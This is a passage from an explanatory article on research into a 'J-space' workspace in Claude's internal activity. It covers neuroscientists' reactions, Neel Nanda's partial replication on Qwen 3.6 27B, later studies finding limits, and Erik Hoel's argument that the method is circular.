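The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, are more favourable. They call the finding a landmark because it gives their theory a mechanistic version that researchers can test, and they find it most interesting that a counterpart of the brain's workspace emerged during training without anyone building it in. Because they think consciousness is nothing more than conscious access, they do not see phenomenal consciousness as a separate problem.

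They also list important differences from the brain. Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. Its workspace has no dedicated cells, and signals pass through its layers in one direction, without the recurrent loops that sustain activity in the brain. They suggest that the sequence of layers, together with the text the model writes and then reads, may partly make up for the missing loops.

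They mainly asked for evidence of ignition, which they expect to be all-or-nothing. They proposed showing a model images at different levels of contrast. J-space activity should switch on at a threshold, while activity in earlier layers should rise steadily.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a related test with text. They replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, activity changed smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed close to one country's pattern as the proportions changed, then switched sharply to the other's. Dehaene and Naccache see this as support for a system with limited capacity, although they are unsure whether its limits resemble human ones.

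They also proposed tests that doctors and psychologists use with people:

- In the local-global test, a person hears sequences such as AAAAB. Predicting the next sound from the last few does not require consciousness, but learning the pattern of the whole sequence does.
- In trace conditioning, a gap separates a signal from the event it predicts. People and animals seem to need conscious access to learn the link across the gap.
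- In tests of error monitoring, researchers look for signs that a person has noticed a mistake or knows the limits of their own knowledge.

An early version of the second test used word sequences in which the first word determined the last. Ablating J-space impaired the model's prediction when other words separated the first and last words, but not when the two were adjacent. This result is preliminary, and the impairment may have appeared only because the gap made the task harder. A fair test would include an equally difficult task without a gap.

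### Tests on other models

Outside researchers can't repeat the Claude experiments directly, because Anthropic hasn't released the models' weights. But the lens is easy to compute for open models, since ten text samples work almost as well as 1,000. Programmers soon published a version for small Qwen and Gemma models (*JLence*) and ready-made lenses for five open models (*jspace lenses*).

Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, tried to replicate the results on Qwen 3.6 27B with two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They used 25 text samples. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the individual results were mixed:

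| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports by swapping directions | weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | moderate success |
| Tasks across languages | replicated |
| Recognising misspelled words | replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the unspoken concept |
| Planned rhymes and multi-step arithmetic | not replicated |

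The result for two-step questions matters most here because, on Claude, the difference between swapping the concept and swapping the answer was the main evidence that the swap did more than insert part of the answer. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose directions are closely related. The failures on rhymes and arithmetic may come from errors in the replication or from Qwen's weaker abilities. Nanda does not report repeating the fourteen-task ablation.

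Qwen's vocabulary includes some longer Chinese phrases, and the lens showed phrases such as "what does it mean" when the model read ambiguous sentences. Pushing the residual stream away from the directions for these phrases made the model less likely to recognise puns and other wordplay, but ablating the directions had little effect. Ablating a direction may therefore miss an influence that a stronger intervention reveals, although stronger interventions are also more likely to disrupt the model in other ways.

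Nanda is persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives imperfect access to it, but takes no strong position on whether this memory resembles a global workspace. Nanda also expects the lens's errors to matter more for changing a model's activity than for reading it. This fits *iLens* (2026), where the J-lens scored poorly at editing representations in small open models.

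Two later studies found limits to what J-space does. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same concepts, so a list of active words can't show who did what. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) found that intervening in J-space had no effect on how three models assign these roles. In two of the models, intervening on the same directions could slightly change what the model said about the roles. J-space may therefore influence reports about who did what without being where the model works it out.

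*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) split a model's activations into a J-space component and a remainder during a task about weighing evidence. Normally, the model accepted 46.7% of the items. Swapping only the J-space component left the rate between 45.0% and 46.7%, whether the researchers built the component from 5 directions or 200. Swapping only the remainder reduced the rate to 0, which was the full effect. This is the opposite of Gurnee and colleagues' result for two-step questions. So at least one task that requires a model to combine information can depend on activity outside J-space.

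### Hoel's objection

In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that the method is circular. He points out that the lens measures how strongly internal activity affects later words, which is close to a definition of reportability. If consciousness is then defined as the availability of information for report, the theory's predictions and the evidence for them come from the same source. They can never conflict, so no experiment could refute the theory, a problem Hoel calls "strict dependency".

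The mathematics supports this description of the lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) derives the lens as an expectation over the outputs the model anticipates. Hoel also notes that much of the same structure appears with the logit lens, which measures even more directly what a model is about to say.

Hoel anticipates the reply that J-space can't be mere reportability because the workspace excludes the final layers, where activity is closest to the output. But Gurnee and colleagues admit that they set this boundary "somewhat post-hoc" and have no principled definition of it. They divided the model into early, workspace and late layers partly by comparing how J-lens directions are arranged in different layers. In Sonnet 4.5, this comparison shows three fairly clear blocks. Hoel cites an early independent analysis of open models that shows no such structure, though many of those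 models can do multi-step reasoning. Nanda found blocks in Qwen 3.6 27B, but they were less clean, with two or three overlapping bands where Claude has one. Hoel argues that if models with and without the blocks behave alike, the blocks are poor evidence about consciousness.

The ablations and swaps don't depend on sharp boundaries between blocks, so this part of the criticism doesn't apply to them. They also test more than reportability. A direction that makes the model likely to say "spider" could have left its count of the legs unchanged, since the model never says "spider" in its answer. Butlin and colleagues accept that the lens is likely to pick out influential directions, but they don't think anyone could have predicted all the effects that Gurnee and colleagues found. Hoel replies that reportable information would naturally be used in reasoning too. In the line-length experiment,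 however, the model used the count to break lines while the count was absent from the lens, which suggests that reportability and use in reasoning can be separated from a model's other uses of information.

A version of Hoel's problem remains even if we set consciousness aside. Gurnee and colleagues claim that J-space is necessary for flexible reasoning but not for automatic processing. They admit they can't predict which kind a new task will be, and they suggest that one could define automatic processing as whatever does not need J-space. Under that definition, the task in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* would count as automatic, and no ablation could contradict the claim. To make the claim testable, researchers would have to classify tasks as flexible or automatic by some other standard before removing anything.
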